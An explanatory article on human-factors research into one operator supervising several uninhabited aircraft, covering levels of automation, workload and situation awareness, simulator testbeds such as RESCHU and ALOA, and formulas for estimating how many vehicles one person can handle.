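# Simulators for one operator supervising several uninhabited aircraft: designs and findings

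## What does it mean for one person to supervise several aircraft?

An uninhabited aircraft has no one on board. Most people call it a drone; technical writers also use UAV, UAS and unmanned or uncrewed aircraft. Someone on the ground still has to run it, and for a long time each aircraft in the air needed at least one crew. Since about 2000, researchers have studied whether one person could supervise several aircraft that mostly fly themselves. They have largely used simulators, in which a real person at a screen works with simulated aircraft, maps and emergencies.

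### Piloting and supervising

A person supervising several aircraft gives each one a goal, such as a point on the map to reach by ten o'clock, lets an autopilot steer, and checks its progress later. A remote pilot steers with a stick, watching the result of each correction on a camera picture before making the next, which leaves little attention for a second aircraft.

Engineers call this supervisory control, which means setting goals for automated systems, monitoring them and intervening at intervals. The US National Research Council's Committee on Human Factors, which held a workshop on the subject in 1983, traced the name to the way a manager deals with staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The committee described the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening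 when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better next time.

Suppose one operator supervises four aircraft, A to D, each with a list of sites to photograph and a deadline for reaching them. (This is a milder version of an experiment in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), in which one person managed four highly autonomous simulated aircraft with targets to destroy in a limited time.) The operator plans four routes, sends them to the aircraft, and watches. Ten minutes later, the authorities close a patch of airspace on C's route, and the operator has to intervene. The arrangement can work because no aircraft demands constant attention. Mitchell and colleagues compared the operator to an air traffic controller, who handles many aircraft at once because the pilots on board fly them.

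*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes the work on each aircraft as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop is keeping the aircraft stable in flight. The next is navigation, which means following a route, arriving on time and staying out of forbidden areas. The outermost is the mission itself, which in the example means deciding which site matters most and whether a photograph is good enough. Checking the aircraft's health, such as its engine and radio link, runs alongside all three loops. The inner loops have priority because an aircraft must stay in the air to take photographs. If D's autopilot quits and the operator has to fly D by hand, the operator has little attention left for A, B and C. Cummings and colleagues compared earlier experiments on multiple vehicles and found that every research team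 had automated the innermost loop without discussing it.

How many aircraft a person can manage depends heavily on which of these loops the person still has to work in. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of experienced drone operators in a simulated control room. An operator could cover up to 15 aircraft with moderate automation when only monitoring their health, but could manage three when running the missions and the cameras. Engineers call both jobs supervisory control, so a figure like "15 drones per operator" means little without a description of the job.

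### Several people per aircraft, and the wish for the reverse

American drones of the Vietnam War period flew under manual control for most of each mission, according to the Department of Defense's *UAS Roadmap 2005*, a 25-year plan for military drones. As early as 1988, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed an aircraft called Condor that followed a program from take-off to landing and could not be flown by hand from its ground station.

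The MQ-1 Predator, an armed reconnaissance drone that the United States used heavily in the 2000s, needed a pilot and a sensor operator. The U.S. Air Force added a mission coordinator when required, which probably explains why some sources give the crew as two and others as three. Many more people supported the crew. Air Combat Command, in *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)*, counted about 55 for a set of four aircraft deployed on 24-hour operations.

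Crews were large partly because each function could be a separate job. The Department of Defense listed a sensor operator, someone with authority to release weapons, a communications officer and a mission commander, and pointed out that moving the pilot from the cockpit to the ground saves little by itself. Habit was another reason. Cummings and colleagues noted that every drone already had the automation to fly without manual control, yet some organisations still insisted that a human "fly" it. They considered this problem more cultural than technological.

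Planners wanted one person to control several aircraft, instead of several people controlling one. The Department of Defense expected this to save manpower and ground equipment, and Porat and colleagues add that fewer operators also means less training. In 2005, the department said the necessary improvements in autonomy were still in their infancy.

Military.com's *One Man, Many Robots* (2003) describes a test in the California desert in which one pilot operated three 200-pound aircraft at the same time, though only through fairly basic manoeuvres. The U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* describes a September 2005 trial over southern Nevada in which one pilot controlled four Predators and could actively operate one while the other three stood by. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator, so the four aircraft needed five people, or 1.25 per aircraft, compared with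 two in the basic crew.

The four-aircraft system became operational in March 2006 and flew missions for the war in Iraq. That July its pilots were still in training and had worked up from one aircraft to three, according to Nellis Air Force Base's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*. Using the system does not seem to have become normal practice. In May 2009 the Air Force's chief of staff, Norton Schwartz, told a defence forum that the service used one crew and one ground station for each Predator, and called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating", as SatNews reported in *Multiple "Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants"* (2009).

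Research has since widened from single operators to teams. Porat and colleagues turned to teams after finding that teams generally did better than one person with the same number of aircraft. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson at NASA, discusses m:N operations, in which m operators share N aircraft; 1:N means a single operator. Their aircraft are small delivery drones, for which both regulators and engineers influence the ratio of operators to aircraft.

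### How much the machine does

Automated systems differ in how much of a decision or action the machine takes over from the operator, which researchers call the level of automation. The usual scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Here is the scale applied to the problem of the closed airspace on C's route.

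| Level | What the computer does | What happens to aircraft C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator draws a new route by hand |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or just one | The operator picks a route from the screen, or accepts the one on offer, and sends it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | The screen proposes a northern detour, and nothing changes until the operator clicks "yes" |
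| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the operator vetoes it in time | C turns north when a countdown ends, unless the operator cancels |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs the operator always, on request, or when the program selects | C turns north, and the operator may or may not see a notice |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | C turns north |

Most of the argument in this field concerns level 5, called management by consent, and level 6, called management by exception. The two differ mainly when the operator is busy with something else. Under consent, C keeps to its old route or circles until someone answers, and with four aircraft the unanswered proposals can pile up. Under exception, C gets its detour on time, but the computer treats silence as agreement, so it also carries out bad plans if the operator is too distracted to object.

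Cummings and colleagues cite a case where management by exception went badly wrong, that of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war. Operators had roughly 15 seconds to veto an engagement, the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the crews had too little training in a very complex system. The batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

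### How busy the operator is, and how well informed

Workload is the demand that tasks place on the operator. It has no natural unit, so researchers measure it in several ways. They attach sensors to the body, give the operator a second, less important task and see how much performance on it drops, or, most simply, ask the operator. Chandarana and colleagues used a common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate a session for mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration, and how well they think they did. Mitchell and colleagues followed an old rule in psychology, the Yerkes-Dodson law, and drew performance as a curve that peaks at moderate workload and falls when the operator has too little or too much to do.

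Utilization is easier to pin down. It is the share of a session during which the operator is busy with tasks:

utilization = time spent on tasks ÷ length of the session

Suppose each of the four aircraft produces four tasks in half an hour, and each task takes 75 seconds. That makes 16 tasks and 20 minutes of work, a utilization of 0.67. A fifth aircraft of the same kind adds five minutes and raises utilization to 0.83. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research for a ceiling of 0.7, so on these invented figures the operator could supervise four aircraft but not five. However, utilization counts a minute of routine clicking the same as a minute of hard thinking, and it doesn't reflect when tasks arrive. If aircraft B and C both need help at 10:12, one of them has to wait, even if the rest of the half hour is quiet.

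Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. If A's fuel gauge reads lower than planned, the operator may miss the reading, see it without connecting it to the headwind A has been flying into, or make that connection without realizing that A can no longer reach its last site and get home. An operator absorbed in C's new route for four minutes can lose track of A in any of these ways. The utilization figure would not reveal this, because an operator who has not noticed a problem is not busy with it.

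### Why researchers used simulators

The most obvious reason for using simulators is that, apart from a few trials and the four-Predator system, no systems in the early 2000s let one person supervise several aircraft. Designers also wanted answers before they built such systems. All the experiments that Cummings and colleagues compared in 2007 took place in simulated testbeds, which are simulators built for experiments, with scripted events and automatic logging of what the operator does.

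Another reason to use simulators is that the moments that matter most, when something breaks or too much happens at once, are rare and dangerous in real operations. Mitchell and colleagues mention a Predator that crashed in Bosnia in 1999 after ice formed on it and the extra work delayed the operators' response past the critical point. To learn from real flights how people in general cope with icing, a researcher would have to put dozens of crews through it, with aircraft that cost $2.7 million each without their sensors, according to the Department of Defense's figures for 2004. Even the first four-Predator flights, which included no planned failures, required six months of training and safety planning. In a realistic simulation, the experimenter can force overloads and failures to happen, an advantage the 1983 workshop had already identified.

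Simulators also give every participant the same events, which allows a stricter comparison than a field trial usually would. If B's engine fails in minute 12 for everyone, just as C's detour comes up for approval, the weather cannot explain why one person coped and another did not. In the NASA study, each pilot supervised 12 simulated food-delivery drones over San Diego in four trials of about 15 minutes. Two pieces of airspace closed during each trial. The experimenters varied whether a closure affected two drones or four, and whether the software suggested new routes. After the first two pilots, they found and corrected inconsistencies in the scenarios, so they analyzed only the other ten pilots' data.

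The Committee on Human Factors acknowledged a trade-off between realism and experimental control. Real systems show how people actually behave but allow little experimental control. Large simulators are expensive and need trained people to run them. Simple laboratory tasks are cheap, but they may leave out the conditions that matter, and their results may not carry over to full-scale operations. The committee also considered experienced participants essential, but they are hard to find because hardly anyone has done this job.

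### What the experiments ask

Experimenters have mainly studied three questions. The first is how many vehicles one person can keep working effectively, a number researchers call fan-out. The second is where an operator with four aircraft directs attention when B and C need help together and A looks fine. The third is what happens when a vehicle or its automation fails, including whether the operator notices, how long recovery takes, and what happens to the other three aircraft in the meantime. The answers depend on one another, since the number of aircraft one person can manage in a quiet half hour may be too many once an engine stops.

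People who run several AI agents now face a similar problem, because the agents work alone for a while and then need a person at moments that are hard to predict. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 software developers for *ParallelPilot*. The developers most often ran three coding sessions at once, and they sometimes missed that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers and reworked the supervisor's five-step cycle into seven stages to suit AI agents, which have more freedom than an autopilot in how they do a job.

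## How do the testbeds work?

RESCHU (Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles) is a simulator from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which one person supervises a small team of aircraft and underwater vehicles. "Heterogeneous" means that the vehicles can be of different kinds. The simulator ran over the internet, so the researchers could collect a lot of data quickly. *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009) describes the design and the first large experiment, in which 74 people each supervised five vehicles for ten minutes.

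### Ten minutes in RESCHU

The operator searches sites along a coast and inland for particular objects, such as a car, a swimming pool or a helipad. The operator works mostly on a map, which shows the vehicles, the sites, and threat areas that the vehicles should avoid. The rest of the screen holds a camera window, a message box, a panel with each vehicle's health and current task, and a timeline of expected arrivals. A bar under the timeline shows how much of the session remains.

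Medium-altitude aircraft, similar to the Predator, and slower underwater vehicles carry cameras to red sites, where the target is already known. A high-altitude aircraft, similar to the Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, goes to grey sites, where nobody has specified a target yet. When it arrives, the operator turns the site red with one click, and a camera vehicle can then go there.

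At the start, the software assigns every vehicle to a site, and time-stamped messages confirm the assignments. Some assignments are poor. For example, the software might send vehicle 3 across the whole map when there is a free site right beside it. Nehme notes that real planning software often has the same flaw. The operator can point and click to send vehicle 3 to the nearer site, but doesn't have to. Threat areas also move during the session. If one moves onto vehicle 1's path, the operator can add a waypoint to route the vehicle around it, or choose another destination.

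When vehicle 2 reaches its site, an alert flashes, and the vehicle waits until the operator clicks to switch on its camera. The camera window then shows what looks like live video. The operator pans and zooms until the object comes into view, then right-clicks to submit it. A message reports whether the answer was correct, in place of the feedback a real operator would get from a commander or teammate, and the software sends the vehicle to a new site. By then vehicles 4 and 5 may be waiting at their sites.

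Nehme fitted statistical curves to the recorded timings. With five identical aircraft, a camera search took about 23 seconds on average, and an aircraft that kept to its assigned route needed attention again an average of about 107 seconds after its last search. Changing a destination or steering around a threat took only two or three seconds on average, so searching with the camera made up nearly all of the operator's measurable work.

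Participants completed a tutorial and practised for about ten minutes. They were told to avoid threat areas, search correctly, shorten trips by reassigning vehicles, and keep every vehicle assigned to a site. But the score they saw at the end counted only the targets they had identified correctly, and the top scorer won a $200 gift certificate. A participant who wanted the prize therefore had a reason to fly through a threat area whenever a detour seemed likely to lower their score more than the damage would. Real operators, who are accountable for the aircraft, would probably be more careful.

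The software recorded everything in an online database. Nehme used these records to calculate the share of possible targets that each person found, how long vehicles waited for a search, and utilization. Utilization here is the share of the session spent on active use of the display, such as adding a waypoint or searching a picture. Time spent watching the map doesn't count, so an operator with a utilization of 54% was not necessarily idle for the rest of the session.

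When experiments run over the internet, researchers can't see what participants are doing at home. Nehme compared 15 people in a laboratory with 15 working remotely and found no significant difference in utilization, waiting times or the number of sites they dealt with. This is only mildly reassuring, because each combination of location and vehicle team had just five people, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Running the main experiment online let Nehme collect its data in about two and a half weeks. Of the 74 participants, 68 were men and only ten had any experience with uninhabited vehicles. The 1983 workshop advised using experienced operators, which is hard to do when collecting data that quickly.

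### Identical or mixed vehicles

The main experiment compared three teams of five vehicles. These are the averages:

| Team | Utilization | Wait for a search | Targets found, of those possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 medium-altitude aircraft | 70.2% | 47.9 s | 23.6% |
| 3 medium-altitude aircraft, 2 underwater vehicles | 63.9% | 36.3 s | 32.8% |
| 2 medium-altitude aircraft, 2 underwater vehicles, 1 high-altitude aircraft | 53.7% | 25.2 s | 28.0% |

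The mixed teams produced less work because the underwater vehicles were slow and the high-altitude aircraft needed only a click, while the five identical aircraft kept operators busy right at the 0.7 ceiling from earlier research. These figures alone can't show whether mixed teams look easier to supervise because of their variety or their slower pace. Scores also didn't rise steadily as workload fell. The least busy operators, who had the most varied team, scored slightly lower than those with the two-type team, though that difference was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was between 23.6% and 32.8%.

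Nehme suspected that variety itself hurts performance, and tested this in a computer model of the operator while holding the amount of work constant. Waiting times rose noticeably once the longest job took more than twice as long as the shortest. One plausible reason is that a vehicle needing a single click can get stuck behind a 40-second search. This result comes from simulated operators, though, and real people might learn to do the quick jobs first.

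Results are easier to interpret when all the vehicles are identical. If people can supervise five aircraft but not six, that limit applies to that kind of aircraft doing that job. In a mixed team, supervising five vehicles could take very different amounts of work depending on the mix. But real fleets are often mixed, so an experiment with identical aircraft may leave out an important problem.

### Independent or linked tasks

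In RESCHU, most vehicles can work independently. The US Navy's space and naval warfare research center in the Pacific created a version called RESCHU SP, in which the vehicles depend on one another and the operator defends an oil platform at sea. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, only surface vessels can identify an unknown contact, and only underwater vehicles can attack an enemy. The aircraft fly set patterns, which the operator changes to keep them out of hazardous areas.

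The operator picks an unknown contact and assigns a surface vessel to it. When the vessel arrives, the operator calls up a picture and judges whether the contact is friend or foe. If it is an enemy, the operator assigns an underwater vehicle, waits for it to arrive, and orders the attack. The operator can cause a delay at each step, and each delay adds to the time it takes to eliminate the attacker.

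Because the tasks are linked, giving the operator more underwater vehicles will not protect the platform any better if the surface vessels are the bottleneck, even if the operator has time to spare. The links also make utilization harder to interpret. An operator who identifies contacts slowly creates fewer attack jobs, so a struggling operator can look less busy than a good one.

Vehicles can also coordinate without involving the operator. Nehme checked the computer model on data from an older experiment, in which people supervised ground robots collecting objects from an unknown maze. Each robot mapped the passages it explored and shared the map with the operator and the other robots. The operator could then plan a better route for one robot, without extra effort, because another had already mapped the passages.

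### Event rate and speeded-up time

If a session gives operators too little to do, they all do well and the experimenter learns little about the design under test. The US Air Force Research Laboratory had this problem with ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy), a testbed that lets the experimenter set the level of automation separately for each task. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reports an experiment on whether automating one task affects performance on another. It did, but participants reported fairly low workload, which limited how far the result could be generalized. The researchers ran a follow-up with more frequent events and harder tasks.

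Raising the event rate makes the results harder to apply to real missions. An interface that works better than another when something happens every ten seconds may not be better on a real patrol, where most of an hour may pass with nothing to do. Nehme acknowledged that the computer model was unsuitable for quiet periods, when people's behaviour became less predictable. A ten-minute session in RESCHU is too short and too busy to show how boredom affects operators.

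Another way to fill a session is to speed up the simulated world. This seems harmless, but the operator still thinks at normal speed. Suppose each of eight aircraft flies for 30 minutes between sites and needs 30 seconds of attention on arrival:

utilization at normal speed = 8 × 30 ÷ (1,800 + 30) = 0.13

At ten times normal speed, each flight takes three minutes, but the operator still needs 30 seconds:

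utilization at tenfold speed = 8 × 30 ÷ (180 + 30) = 1.14

An experimenter who ran a simulator at ten times normal speed would find that the same operators could manage far fewer of the same aircraft. RESCHU probably compresses distance or time in a similar way. In the team with two underwater vehicles, an underwater vehicle took about 174 seconds on average to reach its next site. A real one, which typically moves at walking pace, would cover only about 300 metres in that time.

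### Side tasks

Real operators also answer questions, listen to the radio and watch warning lights. Leaving these tasks out of a simulation can make an interface look better than it is. Ruff and Calhoun describe tests of timeline displays in which people watched slides or film clips and answered questions about them. The tests were quick and cheap, and they showed that a moving timeline was easier to read than a fixed one. But reading the timeline was the participants' only task, and Ruff and Calhoun warned that the findings might not hold for someone switching between several tasks.

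ALOA, by contrast, gives the operator many different tasks. In one version, each 15-minute trial included 30 image-analysis tasks, five rounds of assigning targets and rerouting aircraft, 17 warning lights, and 17 unidentified aircraft that appeared on the map. The operator also had to answer questions in a chat window. In each image task, the operator counted green diamonds among other shapes laid over a picture, as a substitute for the skilled work of interpreting photographs.

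With this many tasks, the experimenter also has to decide how much each one should count. In earlier ALOA experiments, many participants admitted neglecting the demanding image task and concentrating on easier, less important ones that often took a single click. If an experimenter just counts completed tasks, that strategy looks like good performance.

A side task, such as responding to warning lights, can also measure workload, but only if operators treat it as less important than the aircraft. An operator who prefers the warning lights will score well on them but be slow to attend to the aircraft.

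### How experimenters make something fail

An experimenter can remove a vehicle, make the software recommend something wrong, leave out an alert, or display a vehicle in the wrong place.

Losing a vehicle is usually the easiest failure to notice, so simulating a loss mainly tests replanning. If one of four aircraft disappears in minute six, the operator has to decide which of its sites the other three should visit and which to abandon. The loss should be scripted rather than caused by the operator's mistakes. Otherwise weak operators lose more vehicles, and differences in skill confound any comparison of how people recover from a loss.

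Experimenters include wrong recommendations to test whether the operator checks the software's work. They need to know the correct answers in advance, which is one reason for using artificial tasks such as counting diamonds. In the ALOA version with 30 images, the software made eight faulty suggestions in 15 minutes. It gave the wrong count for six images, left a target unassigned in one of five rounds of allocation, and proposed an unsuitable route in one of five rounds of rerouting. The participants knew that the automation was imperfect and had learned in training how to spot such errors.

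People who have just caught an error are likely to look for the next one. Real automation may work correctly for months, so an experiment with frequent errors probably makes operators look more vigilant than they would be at work. The timing of the errors matters too. Ruff and Calhoun report that participants using a highly automated router seemed to become complacent and missed an error after a series of correct results. With software that is right 80% of the time, an experimenter could create or avoid such a series by choosing where to put the errors.

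An experimenter would leave out an alert in RESCHU by letting a vehicle arrive without the usual flashing. The test is fair only if the operator could find out some other way, such as from the timeline. Often the operator does nothing, and the recording doesn't show whether they missed the waiting vehicle or noticed it and thought something else was more urgent. To find out, the experimenter has to ask afterwards or record where the operator was looking.

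Corrupting a vehicle's position takes more programming because the simulator has to track both the true position, which the camera follows, and the false one shown on the map. Researchers at Duke University built a version called RESCHU-SA, for "security-aware", to study attacks that feed an aircraft false satellite-navigation signals. The aircraft's icon moves normally on the map, but the operator can detect the attack by comparing the camera view with the map position. A careful operator will sometimes investigate an aircraft that is not under attack, so the experimenter has to count false alarms as well as detected attacks.

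### Other testbeds

| Testbed | Vehicles | How the tasks connect | Especially useful for studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESCHU | Air and underwater, identical or mixed | Mostly independent | The number and mix of vehicles |
| RESCHU SP | Air, surface and underwater | One vehicle identifies, another attacks | Delays that pass between vehicles |
| MIIIRO | Several aircraft | Mostly independent | Whether people rely on automation |
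| ALOA | Several aircraft | Assigning targets, then rerouting | The level of automation of each task |
| IMPACT | Air, ground and sea | Vehicles carry out joint plans | Giving orders to a whole team |
| OPS-USERS | Air and sea | A shared schedule | When to change the computer's plan |
| RoboFlag | Ground robots | A team game against opponents | Delegating to groups of vehicles |
| MIX | Ground, air and surface | The experimenter chooses | Side tasks and different interfaces |
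| SCOUT | Several aircraft | Targets compete for the same aircraft | Attention and workload |

MIIIRO (Multi-modal Immersive Intelligent Interface for Remote Operation) is a testbed that the Air Force Research Laboratory used before ALOA. The operator has two monitors, a keyboard and a mouse, and can respond by hand or leave some tasks to the automation. Researchers need to offer this choice to find out whether people use the automation at all. In two evaluations, participants preferred to respond by hand.

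ALOA lets researchers automate one task heavily, leave the next mostly manual, and test whether the difference confuses operators. For the image task, the software can offer eight possible counts, highlight one of the eight, or present a single count for the operator to accept or reject. It can also change the level of automation during a session, either when the operator asks or when performance crosses a threshold.

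IMPACT is a larger system for commanding mixed teams of vehicles through high-level orders called plays, as in American football. It runs on Fusion, a software framework from the same laboratory. Rowe, Spriggs and Hooper argue in *Fusion* that interface research needs a testbed that brings people, autonomous software and vehicle systems together. Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues (2015) add in *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* that Fusion's interface has built-in instrumentation for experiments. But with so many components working together, it is harder to tell which of them caused a good or bad result.

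OPS-USERS, another MIT testbed, is built around a computer planner that schedules tasks for the whole team. The operator adds tasks, reviews the planner's schedules, and accepts or adjusts them. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2013) addresses this kind of scheduling, in which an operator and software assign tasks to different vehicles as the situation changes. The operator mainly needs to know when to intervene in the plan, and needs much less skill in handling individual vehicles.

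RoboFlag is a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of robots. The operator can steer single robots from point to point or order a group to carry out a manoeuvre, such as guarding the flag. Because the other team attacks and defends, a plan that worked a minute ago may stop working. The opponents also react to the operator's actions, so no two participants get exactly the same sequence of events.

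MIX, the Mixed Initiative Experimental testbed, is open-source software from the ACTIVE Laboratory. The laboratory's *MIX* (2011) describes it as two connected programs, an operator's control station and a vehicle simulator. Experimenters can change the layout, events and side tasks, such as radio messages, by editing configuration files, without reprogramming. The same control station can also run real robots, so experimenters can test simulator results on them.

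An operator using the US Naval Research Laboratory's Supervisory Control Operations User Testbed (SCOUT) sends a few aircraft after targets that differ in value and deadline. Messages and requests for information arrive during the task. Researchers have often combined SCOUT with eye tracking to see whether changes in the operator's gaze or pupils give early warning of overload.

### What the measures miss

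A task score measures how well the operator achieved the mission's goal, but many factors affect it. A low score in RESCHU can come from searching slowly, picking the wrong car, or leaving vehicles waiting. In Nehme's data, score had a correlation of −0.58 with waiting time and only −0.25 with utilization, or how busy operators were. Squaring these figures shows that waiting time was associated with about a third of the variation in scores and utilization with about 6%, so utilization was a poor predictor of score.

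Vehicle losses matter a great deal in real operations, but they may be too rare in a short session to compare designs. Two operators could both lose no vehicles even if one kept well clear of every threat and the other escaped three times by luck. Recording how close each vehicle came to a threat, or how long it spent inside a threat area, would show the difference. Counting losses also doesn't distinguish a vehicle the operator sacrificed for an important target from one the operator forgot.

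Response times depend on how the experimenter treats missed responses. In ALOA, an unidentified aircraft disappears from the map if the operator doesn't click on it within ten seconds, and the average response time leaves these misses out. Suppose one person clicks on 16 of 17 aircraft in an average of seven seconds, and another clicks on only the four that happen to appear where they are looking, in three seconds each. By average response time, the second person is more than twice as fast, so experimenters need to report the hit rate along with the time. Even then, a long delay might mean that the operator was busy, hadn't noticed the aircraft, or had decided to finish something else first.

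To measure situation awareness, an experimenter can freeze the simulation, blank the screen, and ask where each vehicle is and where it will be in two minutes. The answers can be marked right or wrong, but the interruption is unnatural, and an operator who can't recall a vehicle's fuel level may still know where to look it up. Asking questions during the session avoids the freeze. In ALOA, for example, the operator might be asked in a chat window how long an aircraft's current route will take. But the operator can find the answer on the screen, so this partly tests how quickly people can search a display.

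Nehme asked participants afterwards to rate, from 1 to 5, how aware they had been of things such as vehicles waiting for a response. These ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task. But people can't report what they failed to notice, so an operator who overlooked a waiting vehicle for three minutes may honestly give the top rating.

Eye tracking can fill part of this gap by recording whether the operator ever looked at the vehicle, but an operator can look straight at a fuel gauge without registering what it shows. Researchers also use pupil size as a sign of mental effort, but pupils react to light too, so a bright camera picture can distort the measurement.

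Workload ratings are still standard, but they are now often combined with body sensors. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-SKY, a testbed in which a fighter pilot works with an AI system and a drone. Sensors record the pilot's heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen in the front of the brain, and pilots fill in questionnaires, including workload ratings, after each flight. In the pilot study, the average workload rating fell from 14.4 out of 20 without assistance to 12.6 with an AI that recommended when it should take over, and performance rose from 64% to 89%. But the flights seem to have followed a fixed order, first without assistance, then with a simple autopilot, then with the AI, and then the same three again. The mission stayed almost the same, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

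A rating at the end of a session also reduces the whole session to one judgment. An operator who had nine easy minutes and one in which three vehicles needed help at once may call the workload moderate. Sensors can detect changes within the session, but a racing heart could come from mental effort, stress, or excitement at winning.

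## How is the number of vehicles one person can handle calculated?

An experimenter can find fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can handle, by running the same mission with four aircraft, then five, then six, but this requires testing many people at each fleet size. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University looked for a formula to calculate fan-out from two timings. They developed it for ground robots in simulated mazes, and other researchers have since applied it to aircraft.

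### Fitting other vehicles into one vehicle's neglect time

Suppose aircraft A can fly for three minutes before it needs a new instruction, and giving that instruction takes one minute. The three minutes are A's neglect time (NT), and the one minute is the interaction time (IT). While A flies alone, the operator can deal with B, C and D for a minute each and get back to A just in time. A fifth aircraft wouldn't fit. Fan-out (FO) is the number of interaction times that fit into one neglect time, plus one for A itself:

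FO = NT ÷ IT + 1 = 180 ÷ 60 + 1 = 4

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the formula this way. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), had reached it by starting from the share of the operator's time that one vehicle takes up, which they called robot attention demand:

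robot attention demand = IT ÷ (IT + NT) = 60 ÷ 240 = 0.25

If each aircraft takes a quarter of the operator's time, four aircraft take all of it. Fan-out is therefore 1 divided by the attention demand, which again equals NT ÷ IT + 1. A fleet of that size brings utilization to 100%. A designer who accepted the 0.7 ceiling from earlier research would stop at two of these aircraft, because three would keep the operator busy 75% of the time.

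With Nehme's RESCHU timings for identical aircraft (an interaction time of 23 seconds and a neglect time of 107 seconds), the formula gives 5.7 aircraft. Participants had only five, but each aircraft still waited 48 seconds on average, which the formula doesn't account for.

Neglect time depends on how much decline in a vehicle's effectiveness the operator will accept. Olsen and Goodrich drew a curve of a robot's effectiveness against the time since the user last paid attention to it. The neglect time ends where the curve drops below a minimum that the designer chooses. A higher minimum or a more cluttered environment shortens the neglect time and lowers the fan-out.

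They also warned against lengthening neglect time for its own sake. A robot that moves at half speed takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the user can ignore it for longer, but it also gets less done. A robot that takes its orders in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the user has less free time than before.

### A version based on activity time

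Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), replaced neglect time with activity time (AT), which is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command, whether or not the user is watching it. The difference matters when users don't trust their robots. If a robot often overshoots its turning point, the user may watch it all the way there. The robot is active during that time, but the user isn't free to help another one. Their formula is:

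FO = AT ÷ IT

To connect the two versions, let O be the share of the interaction time in which the vehicle is also active. Then:

AT = O × IT + NT

FO = (O × IT + NT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + O

When O is 1, the vehicle keeps working while the operator deals with it, and the two formulas agree. When O is 0, the vehicle does nothing useful during the interaction, and AT ÷ IT is one lower than NT ÷ IT + 1. If the four aircraft each stop work for the minute in which they get new instructions, the operator can still rotate among all four (NT ÷ IT + 1), but only three are working at any moment (AT ÷ IT).

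Olsen and Wood illustrated the range of fan-out with a car and a factory robot. A car moves almost all the time that the driver is steering, so O is about 1, but the driver can hardly neglect it. Fan-out is therefore about 1, meaning that one person can drive only one car at a time. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so O is 0, but if a day of setup produces 30 days of work, one person can keep 30 robots working.

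### What interaction time includes

Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into four parts. If the authorities close a patch of airspace on aircraft C's route, the operator has to go through all of them:

1. Monitoring and selection: checking the fleet and deciding that C needs attention next.
2. Context switching: recalling where C was going, and why.
3. Problem solving: working out a route around the closed airspace.
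4. Command expression: entering the new route.

In Olsen and Goodrich's experience, people with several robots spent only a small part of the time entering commands. Faster menus will therefore help little if operators spend most of each interaction working out what the vehicle was doing. Olsen and Goodrich recommended keeping that information visible so that users don't have to remember it or search for it again. They thought context switching was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, however capable the robots were.

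Monitoring and context switching should also take longer as the fleet grows, so the interaction time used to calculate fan-out itself depends on fleet size. Suppose the neglect time is 300 seconds, and an interaction takes 20 seconds plus two seconds for every aircraft in the fleet. Timing an operator with a single aircraft would give an interaction time of 22 seconds and a fan-out of 14.6. With nine aircraft, each interaction takes 38 seconds and the formula gives 8.9, so the true limit is just under nine.

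### Measuring the times

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user. They placed a simulated robot at a random spot in a maze, gave it a random goal, and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the neglect times in actual use. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends, and set nearer goals because they didn't trust the robots to get around small obstacles. The researchers also had no good measure of how much a robot's activity overlapped with the user's attention to it.

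To measure activity time, the researchers timed each robot from a command until it stopped making progress or received another command, and averaged the results. They couldn't time interactions directly, because most of an interaction happens in the user's head. Instead, they measured fan-out and divided activity time by it to get a figure they called interaction effort.

The plateau method measures fan-out directly. The experimenter adds robots until the team stops getting more done, which happens when the user has no attention left for another robot. This method takes a lot of time. If the plateau could be anywhere between 4 and 12 robots, the experimenter needs many runs at each number, and a realistic task takes from 20 minutes to several hours.

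The easier method is to give the user far more robots than anyone could use and record how many are active on average. The spare robots distract the user, so this gives only an estimate of fan-out. Olsen and Wood considered the estimate good enough for comparing interfaces.

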